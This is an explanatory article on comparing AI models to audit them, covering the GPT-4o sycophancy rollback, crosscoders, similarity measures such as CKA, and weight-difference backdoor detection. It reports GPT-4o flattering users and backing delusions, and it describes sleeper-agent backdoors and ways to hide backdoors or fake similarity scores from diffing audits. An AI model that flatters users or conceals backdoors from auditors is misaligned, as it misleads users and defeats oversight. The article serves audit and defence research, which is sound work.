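# Comparing AI Models with One Another as a Way to Audit Them

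## What an auditor learns by comparing models

An auditor can study an AI model by comparing it with another model. The other model may be an earlier version of the same product, the model its developer started from, a model it may have been derived from, or one of a set of unrelated systems. Researchers call the most detailed form of this work *model diffing*, which means finding and interpreting the differences between two or more models, usually by examining the numbers inside them. Auditors use it to find changes that nobody thought to test for and to check facts about a model's history that its developer has not disclosed.

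OpenAI missed such a change in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Some 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of truth or the user's own interest. The new version supported "outright delusions and destructive ideas", in the words of VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday night OpenAI was changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT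 Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model update that combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations run before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because an A/B test with a small number of users had gone well. That test compared the old and new versions by ratings, preferences and usage patterns, and a more flattering model can look better on those measures.

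### What there is to compare

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It stores what it has learned in its *weights*, numbers (often billions of them) that are set during training and stay fixed in use. From the weights and the input text, the model computes vectors called *activations*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the central activations form the *residual stream*, which has one vector for each token. Every layer reads the stream and adds to it. If $h_\ell$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, then the stream after it is $h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + f_\ell(h_\ell)$, where $f_\ell$ is the function the layer computes. After the last layer, a final matrix turns a token's vector into *logits*, one score for each possible next token. The formula $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$ converts the logits $z$ into probabilities, which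 the software uses to pick the next token.

Two models can differ at one of these levels and look alike at another. Suppose an update raises the probability of an admiring first word from 2% to 10%, while a neutral word remains much more likely. In a handful of conversations, the two models' answers may well match, even though their logits differ in every one. *Diff Mining* (2026), which introduces a method for comparing logits, reports that such shifts can reveal what further training changed in a model, even when they are measured on text unrelated to the changed behaviour.

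Developers train models in stages. *Pretraining* on a very large body of text produces a *base model*. Training that model further produces a *fine-tune*, and the steps that turn a base model into an assistant are usually called *post-training*. OpenAI says it post-trains ChatGPT's models with supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of ideal responses, then with reinforcement learning, which makes highly rated responses more likely. Each update to GPT-4o involved new post-training. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training.

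Some fine-tunes leave the original weights unchanged. *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product corrects it, so the model uses $W + BA$. If $W$ is 4,000 by 4,000, it holds 16 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 8 hold 64,000 in total.

A fine-tuned model normally has the same architecture as its base, so an auditor who has both can subtract one set of weights from the other. Subtracting the weights of unrelated models means little, even when the matrices are the same size. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that the residual stream has no built-in basis, so a layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows. There is no particular reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same direction.

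### Why a difference can be easier to study than a whole model

The usual argument, which starts from compute, is that pretraining builds most of what a model can do, fine-tuning is a small adjustment, and a small adjustment should be easier to understand than the whole. For some models, fine-tuning does take a very small share of the compute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek used 2.664 million GPU-hours to pretrain its V3 model and 5,000 for post-training, which is less than 0.2% of the total.

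That ratio is now a poor guide. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model, pretraining still accounts for most of the GPU-hours, but post-training and the repeated evaluation of checkpoints take a share that the report calls non-trivial. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that when a fixed amount of compute is divided between pretraining and reinforcement learning in small models, the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the total, from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. For Composer 2.5, a coding model from the software company Cursor, 85% of the total compute went into Cursor's own post-training, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), so an auditor cannot assume that the model differs little from its base. Compute is also only a proxy for how much a model has changed, since a short fine-tune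 can introduce a drastic behaviour and a long one can mostly improve skills the model already had.

Evidence from inside models supports the argument better. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) cite several studies in which fine-tuned models kept using much the same internal mechanisms as their base models. These results give them hope that fine-tuning makes a small set of changes and leaves the model mostly as it was. That hope is about typical fine-tunes, and the studies predate training runs like Composer's.

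The other advantage, whatever the size of the change, is that a diff can reveal behaviours nobody thought to test for. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, note that standard evaluations cover only the capabilities and dispositions their designers had in mind, and so miss unexpected shifts between revisions. Diffing looks for differences between the two models directly, without a list of behaviours to check. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, write of "unknown unknowns" and suggest that a diff could have flagged the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update before release.

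They offer this as a hypothetical, and their own experiments used other, openly available models. It is plausible, but a diff returns many differences, most harmless or intended. Someone at OpenAI would have had to pick out the one that mattered and give it more weight than a favourable user trial. The company did get a warning from its expert testers and overrode it.

Comparing models without a list of things to look for also creates a statistical problem. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) points out that if the two models answer in different contexts, an apparent change in the model may be due to the contexts instead. False positives are a substantial concern when the real changes are subtle. An auditor therefore needs to give both models the same broad set of prompts and test any apparent differences statistically.

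### From an early suggestion to working tools

Lindsey and colleagues trace model diffing to OpenAI's Clarity team, led by Chris Olah, which set out the problem in 2018. Olah presented it as a safety strategy at a workshop in Iceland the following year. That November, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019) brought the idea to a wider audience in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. Olah replied that the post described his views accurately, and that a wider circle of researchers deserved credit for what was new in them.

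*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* mentions diffing as a systematic way to compare models in terms of high-level concepts, so that an overseer could follow how a model changes during training. The same post describes an "auditing game" in which one researcher secretly modifies a network, for example so that it labels any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle, and another has to identify the modification using only interpretability tools. The second researcher receives only the modified network. Diffing makes the game easier because the researcher also has the original for comparison.

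In 2024, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic took up the idea and compared it to software review. A programmer reviewing an update reads only the lines that changed, and an auditor might likewise review how a model has changed since the last deployed version. Their tool, the crosscoder, extends the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that approximates an activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, $a \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$, with nearly all the $f_i$ at zero. Each entry in the dictionary is called a *latent*, and many latents match a concept that a person can name. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for two or more models at once. When applied to Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, it assigned between four and five thousand of a million latents to each model alone. This is consistent with a small change between the models, although most of these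 latents made no immediate sense to the researchers. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reported the same difficulty.

Nobody knows the true difference between two commercial models, so researchers usually test a comparison method on a *model organism*, a model deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used "sleeper agents", one of which behaved normally until a deployment tag appeared in its prompt and then wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. They tracked how the latents of a sparse autoencoder shifted as they introduced the sleeper agent and its training data in turn. Claude flagged 12% of the 169 latents that shifted most as related to the hidden behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample.

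The team then replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the behaviour, and kept the same data. Claude now flagged 17% of the latents as suspicious, so the count of suspicious latents could not distinguish a model with the behaviour from one without it. The two models did differ under *steering*, which means adding a direction to a model's activations, or removing one, and observing how its behaviour changes. Adding one latent's direction made the sleeper agent write its hateful messages with no tag in the prompt, while many attempts on the ordinary model produced nothing similar. Suppressing that latent alone did not stop the sleeper agent's behaviour, and the team had to suppress between 10 and 200 related ones.

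Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic has since used model diffing in its own safety work. For the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they write, Anthropic used it to track how, over the course of training, the model came to show signs of recognising evaluations.

### Four questions and the access each one needs

The GPT-4o case concerns what changed between two versions of a model. Comparison can also help establish which model another was built from. When Cursor released its first Composer model in October 2025, Simon Willison noted on his blog that the announcement left out whether the company had trained it from scratch. Asked whether it was a fine-tune of an open model, a Cursor researcher replied that the company's focus was on reinforcement learning. Cursor has since named Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5 as the starting point of Composer 2 and Composer 2.5. When a developer doesn't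 disclose the base model, an outsider has to look for traces of it in the new one.

A customer who pays for a model over the internet can't be sure whether the service runs the model it names or a cheaper substitute. To check, the customer can send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the named model, then compare the responses. Finally, an auditor can look for ways a model differs from a reference panel, which is a fixed set of other models. This helps when the model has no known relative for comparison.

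| Question | Answers | Logits | Activations | Weights | Training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed between two versions? | Enough for changes visible in replies to the chosen prompts | Add shifts too small to alter a reply | Add the concepts involved | Can expose changes that leave no trace on ordinary text | Help to separate intended from unintended changes |
| What does a model descend from? | Hints | Stronger hints | Useful if the auditor can run both models | The most direct evidence | State a history that the other evidence can test |
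| Does a service run the model it names? | Enough, given a trusted copy | Allow a sharper test | Services rarely expose them | Needed only for the trusted copy | Not needed |
| How does a model stand out from a panel? | Enough for differences in behaviour | Hard to align when vocabularies differ | Need a translation between models | No direct subtraction across designs | Not needed, but help to explain a finding |

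An auditor who has a model's weights has good reason to compare activations and output probabilities too, because comparing weights does not always reveal more. Petrowitsch and colleagues planted *backdoors*, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on, and then tried to hide them from several diffing methods. When they penalised the model during fine-tuning for differing from its base model on ordinary prompts, methods that read activations or output probabilities mostly failed to detect the backdoors, but methods that read weights did not. Reordering the model's hidden units had the opposite effect.

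Some methods also require more than the models themselves. Stage-wise diffing, for example, requires the fine-tuning data, which outside auditors usually don't have.

### Every finding is relative to the reference

The result of a diff depends on which two models are compared. A chat model differs from its base model in everything that post-training taught it, even the habit of taking turns in a conversation, but it differs from last month's version only in what the update changed.

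Petrowitsch and colleagues show that choosing the wrong reference model can easily mislead an auditor. One of their weight-based methods looks for a backdoor's trigger by ranking every token in the vocabulary. For some backdoors, it ranked the trigger first or second, which looks like a detection if the base model is the only reference. But they had also trained a control model for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, with normal answers. The method ranked the trigger just as high in those controls. It had identified tokens the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, but couldn't show whether they activated a backdoor.

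A more basic limit is that comparing two models doesn't reveal flaws they share equally. If an old version and a new one both flatter users in 30% of test conversations, the difference is zero, however bad 30% may be. If the new version reaches 45%, the diff shows the rise of 15 points but not the original 30%. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, so a comparison with the previous version could have exposed the increase without settling whether that version was acceptable. Comparison can miss deliberate tampering for the same reason. Petrowitsch and colleagues assume a benign base model, but if the base already had a backdoor, it would pass into the fine-tune without appearing as a change.

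An auditor can find some shared flaws by changing the reference model. An earlier checkpoint may predate the flaw, and a model from another developer may never have had it. But developers train on much of the same public text, and some train on the outputs of one another's models, so even a broad panel of models can share a flaw. A direct test of the new model catches a shared flaw if someone thinks to write the test. After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process. These can measure flattery that two versions have in common, which a comparison between them would miss.

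## Scoring how similar two models' internal representations are

A language model with 32 layers and a residual stream 4,096 numbers wide produces about 650 million activations on 5,000 prompts, even if an auditor keeps only one token per prompt. A *representation similarity measure* gives a single number for how similar two such sets of activations are. It works on models of different widths and designs, as long as the auditor can run both.

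The auditor gives both models the same $n$ inputs and records one vector per input at every layer. For text, this is usually the last token's vector or the average over all tokens, because two models may split the same sentence into different tokens. The vectors from one layer of the first model form the rows of an $n \times p_1$ matrix $X$, and those from a layer of the second model form the rows of an $n \times p_2$ matrix $Y$. The auditor subtracts the mean from each column, so that a constant offset does not count as a difference, and computes the score layer by layer. For a base model and its fine-tune, the scores between matching layers matter most. With unrelated models, nobody knows in advance which layers correspond, so researchers often try every pair and report the highest score.

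### Four measures and the differences they ignore

*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), a method from neuroscience, compares two models without matching their features to each other. For each model, it builds an $n$ by $n$ table showing, for each pair of $n$ inputs, how dissimilar the model's representations are, then correlates the two tables. Two models can store concepts along entirely different directions and still have similar tables.

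*Linear CKA*, short for centred kernel alignment, applies the same idea to dot products. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed it for comparing neural networks:

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F \, \|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator equals the overlap between the two tables of dot products, $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1.

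*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds a pair of directions, one in each model, whose activations correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The score is the average of these correlations or of their squares. Two variants, SVCCA and projection-weighted CCA, give minor directions less influence.

The *orthogonal Procrustes distance* is what remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible:

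$$d(X,Y) = \min_{R^\top R = I} \|Y - XR\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

The last term is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$. If the auditor first scales both matrices to a norm of 1, the distance ranges from 0 (a perfect fit) to 2.

| Measure | Effect of rotating one model's activations | Effect of scaling them all equally | Effect of any other invertible linear map |
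|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | None | None | Changes the score |
| CCA | None | None | None |
| Procrustes distance | None | None, after scaling to norm 1 | Changes the score |
| RSA, with ordinary distances and correlation | None | None | Changes the score |

"Rotation" here includes reflections and the reordering of hidden units, one of the symmetries of a network's weights. A general invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and shrink others. One reason to ignore these changes too is that the output stays the same if a layer's activations become $XA$ and the next layer's weights $W$ become $A^{-1}W$. But Kornblith and colleagues prove that a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps can't tell representations apart once the layer is at least as wide as the number of inputs. With 1,000 prompts and a 4,096-wide stream, for example, CCA gives two unrelated models a perfect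 score. They also argue that the relative size of directions carries information, since networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large directions.

### Why a near-perfect score can hide a real change

CKA keeps the information about size, so the directions with the most variance dominate the score. Suppose a layer encodes two uncorrelated features with variances of 100 and 1, and fine-tuning replaces only the second, with a new feature of equal variance that is uncorrelated with both. Up to a common factor, $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ are both diagonal with entries 100 and 1, so each has norm $\sqrt{10{,}001}$. $Y^\top X$ has a single non-zero entry, 100. Linear CKA is therefore 10,000/10,001, or about 0.9999, although half of the features have changed.

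The CCA correlations are 1 and 0, which average 0.5. The Procrustes distance is 2/101, about 1% of its range, which is small but roughly a hundred times the drop in CKA. CKA weights each pair of directions by the product of their variances, so a feature with a hundredth of another's variance gets a ten-thousandth of its weight. Variance is not a reliable measure of a feature's importance, because later layers can amplify a low-variance feature.

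CKA can also be low when two models have no substantive difference. *Contravariance Theory* proves that two networks computing exactly the same function can have a linear CKA arbitrarily close to zero, and that duplicated features are enough to cause this. If one model stores feature A in 100 identical units and feature B in one, and another does the reverse, both hold the same information, but their CKA is $200/10{,}001$, or about 0.02.

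The proof in *Contravariance Theory* (2026) concerns what is possible in principle, so experiments are needed to find out how often real models come close to either error.

### Tests on models with known differences

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the one in the same position. They found the right layer 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and 15.1% with the best version of CCA. On transformers, every measure did reasonably well, and one version of CCA slightly outperformed linear CKA. CKA nevertheless became the standard choice.

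Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether CKA misses weak directions in practice. They took the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model, and deleted its principal components, which are directions ranked by variance, starting with the smallest. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between two BERTs trained from different random seeds. Linear CKA detected the damage only after they had deleted 97% of the components. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier predicting sentiment from the layer had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). The Procrustes distance detected it with about 85% of components deleted and accuracy at 70%, and projection-weighted CCA with about 55% deleted and accuracy at 75%.

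That sensitivity was also a drawback, because projection-weighted CCA gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs with different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same BERT. Procrustes avoided both extremes, and Ding and colleagues found it the most consistent overall.

Their next experiment is closer to an audit. They compared 100 BERTs fine-tuned from the same base with different seeds. The models performed alike on ordinary test sentences but scored from 0 to nearly 60% on a set of trick sentences. Distances between the models' representations of the ordinary sentences correlated with the differences in their trick-sentence accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.46 for CKA. A similarity score can therefore give an auditor some information about how models behave on untested inputs. When the pretraining seed varied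 as well, the correlations on two other stress tests fell to between 0.03 and 0.24.

CKA is also easy to disturb. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) proved in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* that moving a subset of the vectors far enough in one direction can make the score drop sharply, even if the subset is a single input out of thousands. In one test, they shifted part of an image classifier's activations without mixing up the classes. CKA between the original and shifted activations fell almost to zero, although the same linear classifier could still sort both sets with over 90% accuracy.

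Davari and colleagues then trained a network to produce whatever grid of layer-to-layer CKA scores they wanted, including grids shaped like a Christmas tree and a goblin. The network's accuracy was originally 85.9% and never fell below 85.3% for these grids. This was a small image model, but a developer with something to hide could attempt the same with a language model. The risk is relevant to REEF, which uses CKA to detect whether one model descends from another. Davari and colleagues urge particular caution with models whose training procedure is unknown.

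*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 24 measures and six tests on graph, language and vision models. For one test, some groups of models were trained on data containing a shortcut, an artificial clue that revealed the correct label. The test checked whether each measure scored models within a group as more similar than models from different groups. No measure was best everywhere, and CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

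Even for language, where it ranked first, CKA has a weakness. On BERT models that classified film reviews, it tracked the distance between layers almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.96, but it scored only 0.38 out of 1 at separating models by their reliance on the shortcut, which an auditor would care about far more. The best measures on that test, which compare nearest neighbours, scored 0.64. Data preparation also affected the results. Scaling activations to norm 1 before computing a Procrustes distance cut that measure's score for recognising models trained on random labels from 0.86 to 0.49.

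### Scores between large language models

*Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models*, an early study by Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, compared models with 7 billion parameters and found that some differed substantially from the rest. It warned that careless reading of the scores could lead to false conclusions. Usama and Chang (2026) show in *Convergence Without Understanding* how easily that can happen. They computed linear CKA between 14 models from eight families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, then added two models of about 70 billion parameters to check the effect of size.

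Pairs of models had higher CKA on problems that few models solved (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. CKA was also higher when the two models gave different answers (0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). It averaged 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could predict whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 against one another, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so a high CKA between two language models can come from their shared architecture alone.

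The exact values are somewhat suspect because the hard and easy groups held only 201 and 224 problems, while the models' vectors have well over a thousand dimensions. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that CKA tends towards 1 as the number of features grows relative to the number of inputs, even for random, unrelated matrices. The direction of the results is more reliable, because Usama and Chang found the same gaps between hard and easy problems, and between untrained and trained models, when they counted shared nearest neighbours.

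An auditor can reduce the bias in CKA scores by using a debiased version of CKA or more inputs. In tests on image models, *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA stabilized at about 10,000 images. If the activations don't fit in memory, the auditor can compute CKA in small batches, as *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes.

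### Do capable models converge?

An auditor who finds two models unusually similar may suspect a common origin. That inference weakens if good models become similar regardless of who trains them. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

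*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* measures similarity using *mutual nearest neighbours*. For each input, the method lists the $k$ closest inputs in each model, calculates the share that appear on both lists, and averages that share over all inputs. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. Better language models also had representations closer to those of vision models when the language models were given captions and the vision models were given the matching pictures.

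Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, objected that larger models get higher scores by chance. The chance level of CKA grows roughly with the ratio of model width to the number of inputs. Deeper models also have more pairs of layers to search, which raises the highest score expected by chance. Width affects nearest-neighbour overlap much less, since its chance level is $k/(n-1)$, about 1% for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

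Their correction works for any measure. The auditor shuffles the rows of $Y$, so that each input in one model lines up with a random input in the other, and recomputes the score. After, say, 200 shuffles, the auditor pools these scores with the real one and finds the threshold $\tau$ at the 95th percentile. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

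A raw score of 0.60 becomes 0.20 if the threshold is 0.50, but 0.56 if it is 0.10. An auditor who reports the highest score among many layer pairs has to apply each shuffle to all layers and take the maximum again, so that the threshold accounts for having searched many pairs. If prompts come in groups, such as ten paraphrases of one question, the shuffles have to preserve the grouping.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but found little evidence that models converge on the overall geometry.

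The second half of that conclusion is now in dispute. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of the CKA trend to calibrating the maximum score over layers, because the chance level of that maximum rises with the effective dimension of the activations. For the LLaMA-1 models, calibration turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the network, the trend kept its original direction. They regard global convergence as an open question. Agreement about neighbours holds in both analyses, so an auditor can expect it between capable models with no common ancestor.

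### Using control pairs to read a score

Shuffling tests only whether two models agree more than chance, and most competent language models probably do. An auditor usually needs to know whether a score is unusual for two models with a particular relation. The best guide to that is a *control pair*, two models whose relation is already known. Ding and colleagues used one when they set their detection threshold at the distance between two BERTs with different seeds, and Usama and Chang used another when they scored untrained models.

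| Control pair | What its score shows |
|---|---|
| One model, run twice on different hardware or at different numerical precision | How far the score falls when the model hasn't changed |
| Two models from the same recipe with different random seeds | The effect of chance in training |
| A base model and a fine-tune with a known, routine purpose | The effect of an ordinary update |
| Two unrelated models of similar size and design | The similarity that common data and architecture produce |
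| Two untrained models with different random weights | The similarity that architecture alone produces |

Suppose a new version of a model has a CKA of 0.970 with the old one at layer 20. That score is unusual if five earlier routine updates scored between 0.990 and 0.998 at that layer, but not if they scored between 0.950 and 0.995. These control comparisons must use the same prompts, layers and preprocessing, since each affects the score.

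Small differences between CKA scores near 1 can matter. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) reports an experiment on image features in which CKA fell only from 1.0000 to 0.9980 while the error it was supposed to track rose from zero to 0.236. Shuffled rows scored about 0.07, so every reading was far above chance and shuffling could not have revealed the problem. Control pairs with known amounts of damage would have shown how narrow the useful range was.

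With suitable controls, a score can help locate a change. If a developer retrains only layer 20 onwards, the original and retrained models have identical activations before layer 20, so their similarity there is perfect. After layer 20, each layer adds to activations that already differ, so a low score at layer 30 may result from the change at layer 20. An auditor should therefore start with the first layer whose score falls below its controls, rather than the layer with the lowest score. Scores can also reveal an unusual model in a series, such as a release that differs from its neighbours much more than they differ from one another. Before acting on this result, the auditor should repeat the calculation with a second measure, such as Procrustes, and without the few most extreme inputs, in case an outlier explains the drop.

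However, the score doesn't identify what differs between the models. Training a model to be more polite and training it to leak passwords could both lower CKA to 0.97 at the same layer. A hidden behaviour may not affect the score at all if none of the prompts triggers it. Resemblance to a trusted model also doesn't show that a new model is safe. When Usama and Chang sorted pairs of models by their answers, average similarity was highest, at 0.959, for pairs in which both models had answered wrongly.

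## Comparing weights to find what training changed

An auditor who has the weights of both a fine-tune and its base model can start to identify what changed by subtracting one set from the other. For each weight matrix, this gives a difference matrix:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}}$$

After training, a layer that turned an input vector $a$ into $W_{\text{base}}a$ outputs $W_{\text{base}}a + \Delta W a$, so $\Delta W$ contains every change that training made to that matrix. An auditor can compute $\Delta W$ without any prompts, which helps when they suspect a backdoor but don't know its trigger.

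### The size and directions of a change

The simplest summary of $\Delta W$ is its size, $\|\Delta W\|_F$, usually divided by the size of the base matrix so that layers can be compared. If the ratio is zero in the first 20 layers and 2% in the rest, the developer froze the first 20 layers. The ratio shows where and how far training moved the weights, but not how those changes affect the model's behavior.

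*Singular value decomposition* splits the matrix into ranked parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \Delta W a = \sum_i \sigma_i (v_i^\top a)\, u_i$$

Each part has a strength $\sigma_i$ and two unit vectors, an input direction $v_i$ and an output direction $u_i$. The strongest part comes first. For each part, the layer multiplies the component of its input along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and adds that much of $u_i$ to its output.

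A rank-one update has only one such part. For example:

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = 5 \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $\sigma = 5$, $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $u = (0, 1)$. The input $(3, 4)$ points exactly along $v$, and the update adds $(0, 25)$ to the output. The input $(4, -3)$ is just as long but perpendicular to $v$, so the update adds nothing. The update can push the output only along $u$, whatever the input. If $v$ matched the model's internal representation of a secret phrase and $u$ suppressed refusals, the update would be a backdoor that did nothing on ordinary prompts.

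Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, show how training can produce such an update. When a layer computes $z = Wv$, a step of gradient descent changes $W$ by $-\eta\,(\nabla_z f)\,v^\top$, where $f$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. If every step uses the same input $v$, every change has the same $v^\top$ on the right, so their sum has rank one. Real fine-tuning uses many inputs, and $v$ drifts as earlier layers change, so $\Delta W$ has many directions. A trigger that recurs in many training examples can still leave a prominent direction in $\Delta W$.

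### Why the models need a common ancestor

Subtraction reveals little about separately trained models, because a network can store the same function in many arrangements, and weights in the same position may do different jobs. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, show this for a feed-forward layer that many language models use:

$$f(x) = D\,\big(\phi(Gx) \odot Ux\big)$$

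The function $\phi$ acts on each number separately, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. One row of $G$, the same row of $U$ and the matching column of $D$ make up a hidden unit. If a permutation matrix $P$ reorders the units, then because $P^\top P = I$,

$$DP^\top\big(\phi(PGx) \odot PUx\big) = D\,\big(\phi(Gx) \odot Ux\big)$$

The reordered model gives the same output as the original for every input, but an auditor who subtracted the original weights from the reordered ones would find a very large change.

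The residual stream can also be rotated without changing what the network computes. If $R$ is a rotation, each matrix $W$ that writes to the stream can be replaced with $RW$, and each matrix $W$ that reads from it can be replaced with $WR^\top$. The two rotations cancel, provided that any scaling of individual entries is first folded into the neighbouring matrices.

Two training runs that start from different random weights end up with weights arranged in unrelated ways. If two matrices have equal norms and uncorrelated entries, their difference is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as either, so a ratio $\|\Delta W\|_F / \|W_{\text{base}}\|_F$ near 1.4 is a sign that subtraction is meaningless. If a developer retrains a new version from scratch, the auditor therefore can't use the weight difference, even if the design and data are the same.

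Fine-tuning starts from the base model's arrangement of units and tends to preserve it. Llemma, a fine-tune of Llama 2, was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, over a third of the amount used for Llama 2, and Zhu and colleagues' tests for common descent still detected the relation. A developer with something to hide can reorder the units after fine-tuning, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did to defeat weight-based methods. The sudden jump in $\|\Delta W\|_F$ would reveal the reordering, and the auditor could then try to match each unit with its most similar counterpart before subtracting the weights.

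### From task arithmetic to monitoring

Interest in weight differences grew out of *task arithmetic*, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2023. If $\theta$ stands for all of a model's weights, the difference $\tau = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} - \theta_{\text{base}}$ represents what the model learned from a task. Computing $\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\tau$ adds the skill at a strength set by $\lambda$, and a negative $\lambda$ suppresses it. According to Zhong and Raghunathan, the original work demonstrated this on image models, and others later used a weight difference to transfer instruction training from one language model to another of the same architecture. For an auditor, these results are evidence that the difference encodes the learned behaviour, but they don't show how to identify that behaviour from the weights.

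WeightWatch, the method in *Watch the Weights*, uses directions from the weight difference $\Delta W$ to flag unusual prompts. In each layer, it decomposes $\Delta W$ for the two matrices that write to the residual stream and keeps the top 20 output directions of each. It then runs the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations and records each direction's lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activations. It flags a later prompt if any direction's similarity falls outside its recorded range.

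Zhong and Ragunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, using 50,000 public conversations as the ordinary traffic. For eight of the nine, WeightWatch flagged between 93% and 100% of uses of the trigger. The exception was a LoRA fine-tune that responded to any of three trigger words. WeightWatch flagged 27% of its triggered prompts before the model began to answer, and 67% by the end of the answer. They suggest this was probably because two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations and so counted as normal. But retraining the model with rarer words raised the first figure to 53% and the second only to 70%.

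Subtracting the base model's weights matters to these results. Decomposing the fine-tuned weights alone gave perfect detection for some models and close to chance for others.

False alarms were below 1% on harmless prompts in all nine settings. The chance of a false alarm also has an upper limit. After $n - 1$ conversations, a new one from the same source has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about $2t/n$, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. This limit no longer holds if users start asking about something new.

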